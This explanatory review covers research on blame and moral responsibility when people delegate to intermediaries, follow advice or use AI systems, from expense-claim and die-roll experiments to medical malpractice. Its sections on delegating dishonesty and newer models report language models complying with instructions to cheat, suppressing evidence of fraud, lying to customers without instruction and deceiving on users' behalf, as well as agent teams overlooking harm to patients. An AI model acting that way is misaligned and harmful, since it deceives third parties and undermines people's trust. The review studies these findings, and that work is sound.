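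However, putting another person in between does not always protect the decision-maker. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news. The decision-maker's continued control of the decision may also matter, although Coffman's passive intermediaries provided some protection without taking over any decision.

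Unlike most of these intermediaries, an adviser doesn't make the decision. Player A had to accept B's decision, but an employee who follows advice still decides whether to claim. If observers mainly punish whoever made the final choice, advice should protect the employee much less than delegation would, and the adviser should receive little punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher give the example of managers who may hire consultants partly to shift blame for unpopular decisions, even though consultants only advise, but their experiment did not test this.

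### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility among AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one task, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program could catch nearly all cases or keep costs down, but not both. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight coders built the program than when a single agent did. For two other models the gap was about 35 points, and for the remaining two it was 5 or less. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less in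 a second task, recommending news articles. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped with most models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The behaviour resembles that of human bystanders, but the cause may be different. Srinivasan and colleagues count it as diffusion when agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would prevent alone. They did not test for anything like the guilt or fear of blame that Darley and Latané describe. Each coder was also assigned a part of the program, while the bystanders had no assigned roles, so a coder that leaves the rest alone may just be following instructions. One result counts against this explanation. When the researchers told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, the gap in the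 sepsis task did not close. But those coders were told to fix problems they observed, while the safety lead had to make sure that the finished program was safe. The lead may have done better because it had a reason to look for problems.

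## Delegating a dishonest act to a machine

Suppose the employee gives the receipt for the £60 dinner to an AI agent that can submit claims, and types "maximise my refund". The agent describes the friend as a client and sends the form. Unlike someone who follows advice, the employee has written nothing false and may never learn what the form contained.

This could lead to more false claims because the employee may ask a machine to do something they would not do themselves, and the machine may do something that a human assistant would refuse to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

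### From explicit rules to a vague goal

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60. Because the researchers knew the rolls, they could tell who had lied, which they can't do when only the participant sees the rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

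| Who reported | What the participant did | Equivalent in the expense case | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | Filling in the form | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | "If the guest is a friend, write 'client'" | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | Handing over a colleague's padded claims to copy | about 50% |
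| A machine given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | "Maximise my refund" | 12–16% |

The machines were very simple. The one with the dial changed rolls at random until their total reached a target that depended on the setting. The results therefore reflect how people give instructions, and would probably be much the same with a more capable machine.

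For the last figure in the table, it is safer to say that about 85% of participants did not insist on accuracy than that 85% set out to cheat, because some who chose a middle position on the dial may not have known what it would do. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would count as dishonest 86% of the time, about as often as the participants did. But the participants were not picking at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

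Köbis and colleagues expected people to cheat more when they instructed a machine through examples or goals, but not when they gave it explicit rules. Yet honesty fell from 95% when people reported die rolls themselves to 75% when they wrote rules for the machine. Vague instructions can't explain this drop, because people who wrote rules had to spell out each lie. One possible reason is that people who report for themselves must lie again at every roll, while people who write a rule decide once, before seeing any roll.

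### Why a vague goal is easier to give

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal makes it easier to cheat and still feel honest. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" can leave the machine to work out the lie instead of having to spell it out, as in "when I roll a two, report a six." In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and then looking the other way. The employee who types "maximise my refund" can likewise believe that they only wanted what the company owed them.

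A vague goal might protect people's self-image because they don't know what the machine will do, or because they never have to call their choice cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested these explanations separately in an experiment with 788 people, all of whom used the dial. Half could see a table showing which numbers the machine would report at each setting. Independently of this, half saw the dial's usual labels, and the others saw labels that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

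The table made no detectable difference to the settings people chose. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7, the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. People did use the table, since those who had it tried more settings and predicted their earnings more accurately. The labels mattered much more. The average setting was 4.80 with "profit" and 3.56 with "cheating", and the most popular choice moved from one end of the dial to the other.

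So people were willing to cheat even when they could see exactly what the machine would report, if the dial was labeled in terms of profit. This suggests that the neutral description helps them excuse cheating more than ignorance of the outcome does. However, as with the advice to lie, participants may have taken "maximize profit" as permission from the researchers, and they are less likely to have taken "maximize cheating" that way. Even with the "cheating" label, 20% of people chose the most dishonest setting. Guilt was low in every group, and neither the table nor the labels changed it, so the ratings don't show that people used the neutral label to escape guilt.

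The maker of an expenses tool would probably deter few false claims by showing a preview of the likely refund. Renaming the "maximise refund" option to "claim private meals as business" might deter more.

### When people could do the task themselves

The participants in the first study had no choice about delegating, whereas an employee usually does. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could use it or report the rolls themselves. About half used it, whichever kind of instruction it took. This contradicted Köbis and colleagues' prediction that more people would use the machines that took vaguer instructions, as would be expected if people delegate in order to cheat comfortably. Those who chose to delegate were about as dishonest as those who had to delegate in the first study.

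Offering the machine led some people to cheat who would otherwise have been honest. Of the 200 people offered the dial, 99 used it, and about 85% of those did not choose full accuracy. Even if everyone who reported for themselves was honest, that means 42% of the whole group cheated, compared with about 5% of people who were never offered a machine.

Some evidence suggests that people seek out this kind of excuse. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 with someone else and could involve ChatGPT in making the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve ChatGPT, perhaps because they had more need of an excuse. But because participants chose whether to involve it, those who did may already have planned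 to give less.

Delegation can also make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found this in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said after trying delegation that they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

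### Asking a person and asking a machine

None of this shows that people would ask a machine to cheat more readily than they would ask another person. To test that, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. By the writers' own account of what they wanted, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot (*p* = 0.12).

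The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 would keep 65 cents if they declared all of it and the whole dollar if they declared nothing. This time people asked the machine to cheat slightly more than they asked a human agent to. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and neither human raters nor GPT-4 could detect it in the wording of the instructions.

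The agents themselves differed far more. The table shows how often they followed instructions to cheat as much as possible, such as one that included the words "please cheat for the maximum".

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the person who wrote their instructions wanted, which means that many of them gave up money to stay honest. The gap between human agents and GPT-4 in the die-rolling task remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, giving GPT-4 those written for people and people those written for a chatbot.

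Greater compliance can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for more of it. Of the 390 writers, 55 (14%) asked the chatbot for maximum cheating in the die-rolling task. At that rate, about 13 of every 100 writers would get fully dishonest reports if they gave their instructions to GPT-4, compared with about 6 if they gave the same instructions to human agents.

People who typed their instructions could be as vague as they liked, yet they asked for cheating about as often as people who had to state explicit rules, and much less often than people who used the dial. They had first watched videos of an agent carrying out honest and dishonest instructions, which made it harder to claim ignorance. They also had to find their own words, whereas the dial offered "maximize profit" as a ready-made option. The very high rates of cheating with the dial may therefore apply better to software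 with a "maximise refund" button than to an employee typing into a chatbot.

### Prohibitions and newer models

Köbis and colleagues gave the most dishonest die-rolling instructions to four language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. GPT-4's figure is a little higher than in the table because the researchers sampled its answers differently. In the tax task, all four models complied less often, but still more than half the time.

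The researchers then tried adding a warning to either the developer's background instructions to the model or the end of the user's message. They tested a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and a strict prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of these warnings. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's message. This combination was also the most effective in the tax task, where milder warnings at the end of the user's message worked on every model except Llama.

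A user who wants to cheat won't add such a sentence, but software can add it automatically, as it did in these tests. Köbis and colleagues think that writing a separate prohibition for every task is impractical. This is a serious problem for a general chatbot but less of one for an expenses tool, which has only one job. Its maker could append "never describe a private meal as a business meal" to every request.

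These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones vary a great deal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models as company agents instructed to protect profits by suppressing evidence of fraud and violent crime. GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, GLM 4.7 always complied, and Grok-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking complied half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also always refused, even though it had inflated almost every die roll when asked, so a model that won't hide a violent crime may still pad an expense claim.

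Some recent studies test whether AI models lie when nobody has explicitly asked them to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had 18 models act as customer-service agents for companies that would gain by denying customers something they were owed. Some model families lied without instruction much more often than others. In *DecepEval* (2026), inducements such as incentives and pressure increased deception in nine leading models, including those that otherwise rarely deceived.

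*Trilemma* (2026) is closest to the case of the vague employee. Nine models acted as personal assistants in a shared task, and all of them did things no one had asked for, including deception on their users' behalf. The outcome usually suited the user, so the user had little reason to ask how the assistant had achieved it. An employee who types "maximise my refund" could likewise benefit from a lie they never wanted. The finance department would struggle to tell this employee from one who hoped for a lie because, as Rahwan points out, a log records the instruction but not the intention behind it.

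None of these newer tests repeats the die-rolling or tax task, so they don't show whether current models would comply as often as the older ones did.

### Guilt when a computer shares the decision

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), Kirchkamp and Strobel studied these feelings more directly, when a person and a computer decide together.

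In an experiment in Jena, 399 participants played a version of the dictator game. The people deciding could take €12 each and leave €2 for someone else, or give everyone €10. Some decided alone, some with another person and some with a computer. When two parties decided, the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose it as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this, so they had as much reason to expect the unequal choice from a computer as from a person.

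People who decided with another person felt less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone, by 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Replacing the human partner with a computer changed felt responsibility by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Guilt was less than one point higher with a computer than with a person. The frequency of selfish choices did not differ significantly between the groups, though it was highest with a human partner and lowest among people who decided alone.

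The experiment therefore found no sign that a computer relieves guilt better than a human partner. It could have missed a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the difference in guilt runs from −10 to 12 points and each group had only about 60 decision-makers. All of them, including those who chose the fair split, rated how guilty they would feel if the unequal split went ahead. An early conference abstract, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports none.

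Nobody gave this computer any instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people feel less guilty after telling a machine to "maximise my refund".

### Punishing people who delegate to machines

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people are more forgiving when a machine is involved. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. For half, the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do in each possible case.

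These are the average adjustments when the chosen answer was wrong and the third person got no bonus, in units worth 10 cents.

| Type of delegate | Decision-maker relied on own work | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Machine | +8.53 | +12.96 |

All four averages are positive, so people mostly rewarded decision-makers even after a failure, and "escaping punishment" here means receiving a larger reward. Delegating to a machine increased the reward by 4.43 units compared with failing alone (*p* = 0.041), while delegating to a person increased it by only 0.97 (*p* = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

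That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. One difference can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ from each other. Here the two differences are about 3.5 units, or 35 cents, apart. A rough calculation from the published *p*-values gives a *p*-value of about 0.2 for this gap, so chance could well explain it. An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel summarise, also points the other way. Observers in that experiment rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, whatever the outcome.

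The decision-makers in the puzzle experiment did not seem to expect the machine to protect them. 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could again be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, which suggests that they were trying to get the third person the bonus.

The harm in this experiment also came from an honest mistake. Nobody told the algorithm to get the puzzle wrong, and the decision-maker gained nothing when it did. An employee whose agent submits a false claim gave the instruction that led to the claim and is £60 better off. Observers who forgive someone for trusting a fallible machine might be much less forgiving of the employee.

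### Keeping the money when a machine makes a mistake

People may also feel less guilty about a machine's mistake even when they haven't delegated anything to it. For example, an employee might say nothing when the company's payment software refunds £600 instead of £60.

Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 303 people to imagine finding, after leaving a shop, that they had paid $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. On a scale from 1 to 7, their intention to report the error averaged 5.60 with a human cashier, 5.03 with an AI checkout and 4.48 with an ordinary self-checkout machine. Expected guilt about staying silent was also highest with the human cashier. These choices were imagined, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine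 as with a person.

In these cases the machine is on the other side of the transaction. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's study, by contrast, the computer was a partner in the decision, and a human bore the loss. Feier and colleagues measured how other people reacted, not how guilty the decision-maker felt. An employee might therefore keep the software's overpayment without feeling guilty, yet feel as guilty about making a false claim with a machine's help as with a colleague's.

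## Whether AI advice lowers blame as much as human advice

When the finance department finds out about the £60 dinner, the employee may say that a colleague or a chatbot advised them to claim it. How much this helps depends on what people think led to the claim. According to attribution theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, observers attribute an act either to the person's character and beliefs or to the situation. They judge people more harshly for acts that seem free and intentional than for acts that seem to result from outside pressure.

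Advice to make the claim should therefore lower the employee's blame, because the claim looks less like their own idea. But the theory supports two opposite predictions about advice from a machine.

AI advice may excuse people as much as human advice does. An outside influence can excuse someone without taking on any blame. If a careful driver skids on black ice, we blame the driver less, and nobody blames the ice. A chatbot's advice could similarly excuse an employee who breaks a rule.

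One hypothesis is that AI advice excuses people less than human advice does. Suppose observers divide a fixed amount of blame between the person who breaks a rule and the adviser. If a colleague advised an employee to break the rule, observers can assign some of the blame to the colleague, who has intentions and should have known better. If the advice came from a chatbot and observers think it has no intentions, they can't blame it, so the employee gets all the blame. Leib and colleagues predicted this before running their experiment on punishment. They also expected people to punish someone more for ignoring a human's advice to behave well than for ignoring the same advice from an AI system.

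### Advisers with a reason to please

Human advice can protect someone from punishment even when the adviser is plainly not independent. In the experiments reported in *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* (Coffman and Gotthard-Real, 2019), participants could behave selfishly, and others could punish them for it. In some versions, the person choosing had an adviser with an incentive to tell them what they wanted to hear, because of a relational contract, an informal understanding that pleasing a client leads to more business. Everyone knew about this incentive, yet advice to be selfish still reduced punishment, by an amount Coffman and Gotthard-Real call substantial.

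This is hard to explain if observers see advice as outside pressure, because advisers who want to please their clients put little pressure on them. The employee could get similar advice from a junior colleague who hopes for a favour in return. A finance manager who knew this would have good reason to ignore the advice.

Perhaps observers treat advice as evidence about the facts, and think the selfish choice may have been necessary if someone recommended it. In the expense case, the manager might infer that the dinner was more business-related than it seemed. Coffman and Gotthard-Real paid participants to report their beliefs accurately, and found some evidence that advice lowered punishment by making the selfish choice seem more necessary.

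Beliefs about the facts can't be the whole explanation, because follow-up experiments showed that advice also changed how moral the choice seemed. In an early version of the research, advice reduced punishment even when the adviser knew no more than the person choosing, and even when the punisher knew for certain that the choice had been selfish. It isn't clear why a recommendation that contains no new information should change anyone's moral judgment. Asking for advice may look conscientious, or the advice may suggest that other people find the choice acceptable. In the die-rolling experiment, advice to lie made the people who read it see lying as more common and more appropriate, and it might affect observers in the same way.

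In the data, selfish people also appeared to behave more selfishly when advisers were available. They may have expected lighter punishment, as Bartling and Fischbacher's players seem to have done when they delegated an unfair choice, or the advice may have settled their doubts. In either case, an organisation that hires an eager-to-please consultant could behave worse and also be punished less for it.

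All these advisers were human. If observers forgive people who follow a flattering consultant, they might also forgive people who follow a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Punishing people who followed AI advice

To compare human and AI advice, Leib and colleagues gave 60 people a real choice between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while giving the other £1.60 to a United Nations programme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous. Human advisers and the language model GPT-4 had written the advice from similar instructions, and the human advisers could earn £2 if a reader followed theirs.

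A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much of their own money to spend on punishing the person who had made the choice, for each combination of advice and choice. Each point they spent cost that person 12p. The table shows the results for selfish choices.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment | Money taken from the person who chose |
|---|---|---|
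| None | 5.41 | 65p |
| AI, to be selfish | 4.33 | 52p |
| Human, to be selfish | 4.35 | 52p |
| AI, to be generous | 6.03 | 72p |
| Human, to be generous | 6.21 | 75p |

Advice to be selfish reduced the average punishment by about a fifth, or 13p. The reduction was almost the same whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4p less punishment with AI advice to roughly 4p more. Even at the upper end of that interval, AI advice would have reduced punishment by about 70% as much as human advice. This is good evidence against the idea that AI advice leaves all the blame with the person who follows it.

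The punishments were too small to make selfishness unprofitable, and advice reduced them only slightly in absolute terms. Without advice, people who chose selfishly kept £3.35 on average after punishment. Those who chose generously kept £2.17, because evaluators spent almost two points punishing even them. About a quarter of the evaluators never punished anyone.

The evaluators did not read the advice and learned only which option it favoured and whether a human or an AI system had written it. This isolates the effect of who gave the advice, but it removes differences that could matter in an office, where a chatbot might write three confident paragraphs and a colleague might only say "I would". The evaluators also learned that the human advisers had worked from a set of instructions. Because these advisers were hardly acting freely, the evaluators had less reason than usual to shift blame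 onto them. A manager who says "claim it" of their own accord might protect an employee from blame better than these advisers did.

Each evaluator also judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, whereas a finance manager usually considers a single case. Seeing both kinds of adviser side by side may have led some evaluators to exaggerate the difference between them, and others to treat the two alike for the sake of consistency. The order in which evaluators saw the different kinds of advice did not affect the results, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. Analysing only each evaluator's first decision would avoid the problem but leave only about 63 evaluators for each combination.

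The selfish choice also broke no rule, since participants were free to keep the £4. An employee who describes a friend as a client is lying, and observers who accept "I was advised to" as a partial excuse for selfishness may not accept it for a lie.

### Does the adviser take any of the blame?

After each punishment decision, evaluators divided responsibility between the person who chose and the adviser on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When people had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for human advisers and 35.74 for AI advisers, so evaluators held people slightly more responsible when the advice came from AI. Leib and colleagues had predicted the same pattern for punishment, but evaluators punished both groups equally.

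Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons for this mismatch. Evaluators may not have wanted to pay for the extra punishment, or their ratings may not have reflected what they thought. The split scale also drew attention to the adviser, while the punishment question was only about the person who chose. In a follow-up survey, 34% of those who correctly predicted the punishment results said punishment should focus on the person who chose. Evaluators who never punished showed the same pattern of responsibility ratings as everyone else, so a lack of interest in punishing does not explain the mismatch.

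The results on responsibility and punishment may be consistent. The person who chose was assigned 62.2% of the responsibility after human advice and 64.3% after AI advice. If people punish in proportion to these shares, an average punishment of 4.35 points after human advice implies 4.49 after AI advice. That difference is worth less than 2p, and the experiment was too imprecise to detect it.

The responsibility result is also weaker than the punishment result. Leib and colleagues had not preregistered a prediction about responsibility, and the difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). Because the scale split responsibility between the adviser and the person who followed the advice, people may also have held AI advisers less responsible without judging those who followed them any differently.

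Separate ratings for each party avoid this problem. Researchers used them in three surveys, which together included about 4,200 American adults, to study blame when public officials rely on algorithms. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm's advice, or ignored it. In the first two surveys, the advice could also come from a probation officer, or from both the officer and the algorithm.

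In those two surveys, participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. In the third, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. These results count against the idea that observers divide up a fixed amount of blame. They also show that following advice does not always reduce blame. It made no reliable difference whether the adviser was an algorithm, a person or both.

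Advice helped selfish people but not the judge. The judge gained nothing from the decision, so there was no selfish motive for advice to make look better. A judge also has a duty to use their own judgment. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants in the third survey were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on their own judgment. This belief statistically accounted for about two thirds of the small increase in blame, although such an analysis can't prove that the belief caused the increase. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's advice might protect an employee who submits a doubtful claim from blame, but not a finance manager who approves the claim on the software's advice.

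Some people refuse to blame a machine. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), 555 people read about a repairman who can let a runaway train in a coal mine crash, killing four miners, or divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. He asks a human or robot assistant for an opinion. Of the 370 people who read about a robot, 38.9% said in their own words that a robot was not a proper target of blame, and the researchers excluded them.

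Among the people who remained, robots got more blame than humans. On a scale from 0 to 10, robots averaged 4.16 and humans 3.30 when they recommended diverting the train, and 5.26 and 3.39 when they recommended against it. If the people who rejected the idea of blaming a robot had been counted as giving it zero, the robots' average would have been below 3, lower than the humans' average. The public is divided over whether a machine can share the blame, so an average may not describe many people's views well.

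The researchers excluded another 18% of the sample because these participants either didn't think giving advice deserved blame or divided blame between the adviser and the repairman. This was reasonable in a study of how people judge advisers, but it means the averages leave out the people who most clearly saw blame as shared.

*The Power of Advice* (Hanson, Starr and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the same experiment and concludes that people blame an adviser about as much as they would if the adviser had made the decision. This again fits poorly with the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame, since an adviser who only contributes to a decision should then get less blame than someone who makes it alone. But the participants rated only the adviser, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the repairman's blame changed.

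People who follow bad advice may judge their own responsibility differently than observers do. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine following a suggestion that turned out to be wrong. Participants felt less responsible when the suggestion came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. If this holds in real life, employees may expect "the chatbot told me" to excuse them more than it does. The evidence is mixed, however, because people in the die-rolling experiment assigned human and AI advisers about the same share of responsibility.

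### The penalty for ignoring good advice

People can also be punished more for ignoring advice. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who were selfish after advice to be generous received an average punishment of 6.12 points, compared with 5.41 for those who had no advice, which cost them about 8p more. The penalty was slightly smaller for ignoring an AI system than for ignoring a person, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.279).

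Attribution theory explains this penalty well. If the advice pushed someone towards generosity and they were selfish anyway, the selfishness must have come from them. They also can't say the generous option never occurred to them. An employee who asks a chatbot about the dinner, reads "no, this is a private meal", and still claims it has lost the excuse of misunderstanding the policy.

However, evaluators also punished generous people slightly more if they had ignored advice to be selfish. When that advice came from a human, evaluators spent an average of 2.24 points on punishing them, compared with 1.92 points for generous people who had no advice. Attribution theory predicts the opposite, because someone who resists bad advice should seem especially generous. Some evaluators may dislike it when people ignore any advice. That dislike can explain only part of the penalty for selfish people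 who ignored advice. Evaluators spent more on punishing people who had ignored advice than those who had followed it, by 0.50 points for generous people and 1.78 points for selfish people.

Asking for advice is therefore a gamble for an employee who intends to make the claim anyway. In the results for selfish choices, a "yes" reduces the punishment by 1.07 points and a "no" increases it by 0.71. If others will learn the answer, asking lowers the average punishment only when the chance of a yes is above 40%. The chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. An employee who asked a similarly agreeable chatbot would, on average, be punished slightly less than one who didn't ask.

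The odds improve further if the employee can hide unfavourable advice. Evaluators in the experiment knew about all the advice, but a real employee can show the finance department only the favourable answers. A careful manager would therefore give little weight to a screenshot of a chatbot's approval without knowing how many times the employee had asked. The lenient treatment of people with eager-to-please advisers suggests that many observers would not be so careful.

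In a second experiment, with 1,326 participants, Hanson and colleagues tested moral decisions about someone else, varying whether a human or a robot made the decision and whether a human or a robot gave the advice. Participants again blamed decision-makers more for ignoring advice, especially when a robot ignored a human. People seem to expect machines to listen to humans more than they expect humans to listen to machines, so an employee could be blamed slightly less for ignoring a chatbot than for ignoring a colleague.

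The surveys about the judge found no special penalty for ignoring advice. In the first two, a judge who ignored an algorithm's recommendation of prison received about 6% more blame than one who decided alone, but following bad advice increased blame by at least as much. In the third, participants who trusted experts most blamed a judge who ignored the algorithm about a third more than participants who trusted experts least did. People who distrust experts may consider it sensible to ignore their advice.

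### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Doctors who ignore AI advice could face legal consequences. American juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, partly by asking whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who follow unusual AI recommendations would increase their risk of liability, because the law favours standard care.

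*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment run in March 2020 with a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

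Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the care the doctor gave and whether the AI system had recommended it.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
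|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.

In 2020, agreement from the AI system raised the American ratings by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.68. By 2023, the effect of AI agreement had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, and the effect of giving the standard dose had fallen to 0.29. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but differences in the samples and the wording of the question could also explain the 2023 results. In Germany, AI agreement made the most difference when doctors judged a colleague who had given the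 nonstandard dose.

The safest course for a doctor was to accept a recommendation of standard care. When the AI system recommended the nonstandard dose, participants in the later study rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, since a doctor could follow either the advice or standard care, but not both. The legal scholars had expected a worse result for doctors who follow unusual AI advice.

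These experiments do not show whether AI advice lowers liability overall. Every doctor in them had an AI system, so agreeing with it may have protected doctors, or disagreeing with it may have hurt them. The experiments also included no human adviser for comparison. And because the patient was always harmed, a doctor who rejected the advice seemed, in hindsight, to have turned down a better treatment, while one who accepted it had at least only repeated the AI system's mistake.

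Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in imagined malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

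This suggests that disagreeing with a correct AI system hurts a radiologist much more than sharing its mistake helps. There were at most about 270 people in each group, so the drop of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, while the rise of almost 19 is unlikely to be. The radiologist without AI had missed the same bleed, so the difference comes entirely from what the AI found. As with the employee who was told not to claim, the correct advice made the error harder to see as understandable.

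Learning how often an AI system is wrong can reduce blame. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, the share who sided against the radiologist fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right unless they learn otherwise. The error rate may also have led participants to think such bleeds are hard to see. Defence lawyers could use this finding, though in a real trial the other side would have its own experts to explain the same numbers.

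How a radiologist uses the AI system also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in March 2026, in which some of the same researchers gave mock jurors another imagined malpractice case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the share siding against the radiologist fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice, close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. A second reading may show that the radiologist considered the AI system's warning before disagreeing, which looks less careless than dismissing it. But AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that a second reading might not help if the AI system also missed the problem.

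A second reading also takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI. Radiologists can protect themselves more easily by agreeing with the machine. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that they have a reason to agree because the consequences of wrongly disagreeing are serious. This could lead a doctor to accept a recommendation they believe is wrong. However, Tobia and colleagues point out that the ratings apply only once a patient has been harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI system is mistaken may still face less risk by rejecting its advice, because an unharmed patient has little reason to sue.

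## How blame is divided among the user, the AI system and its maker

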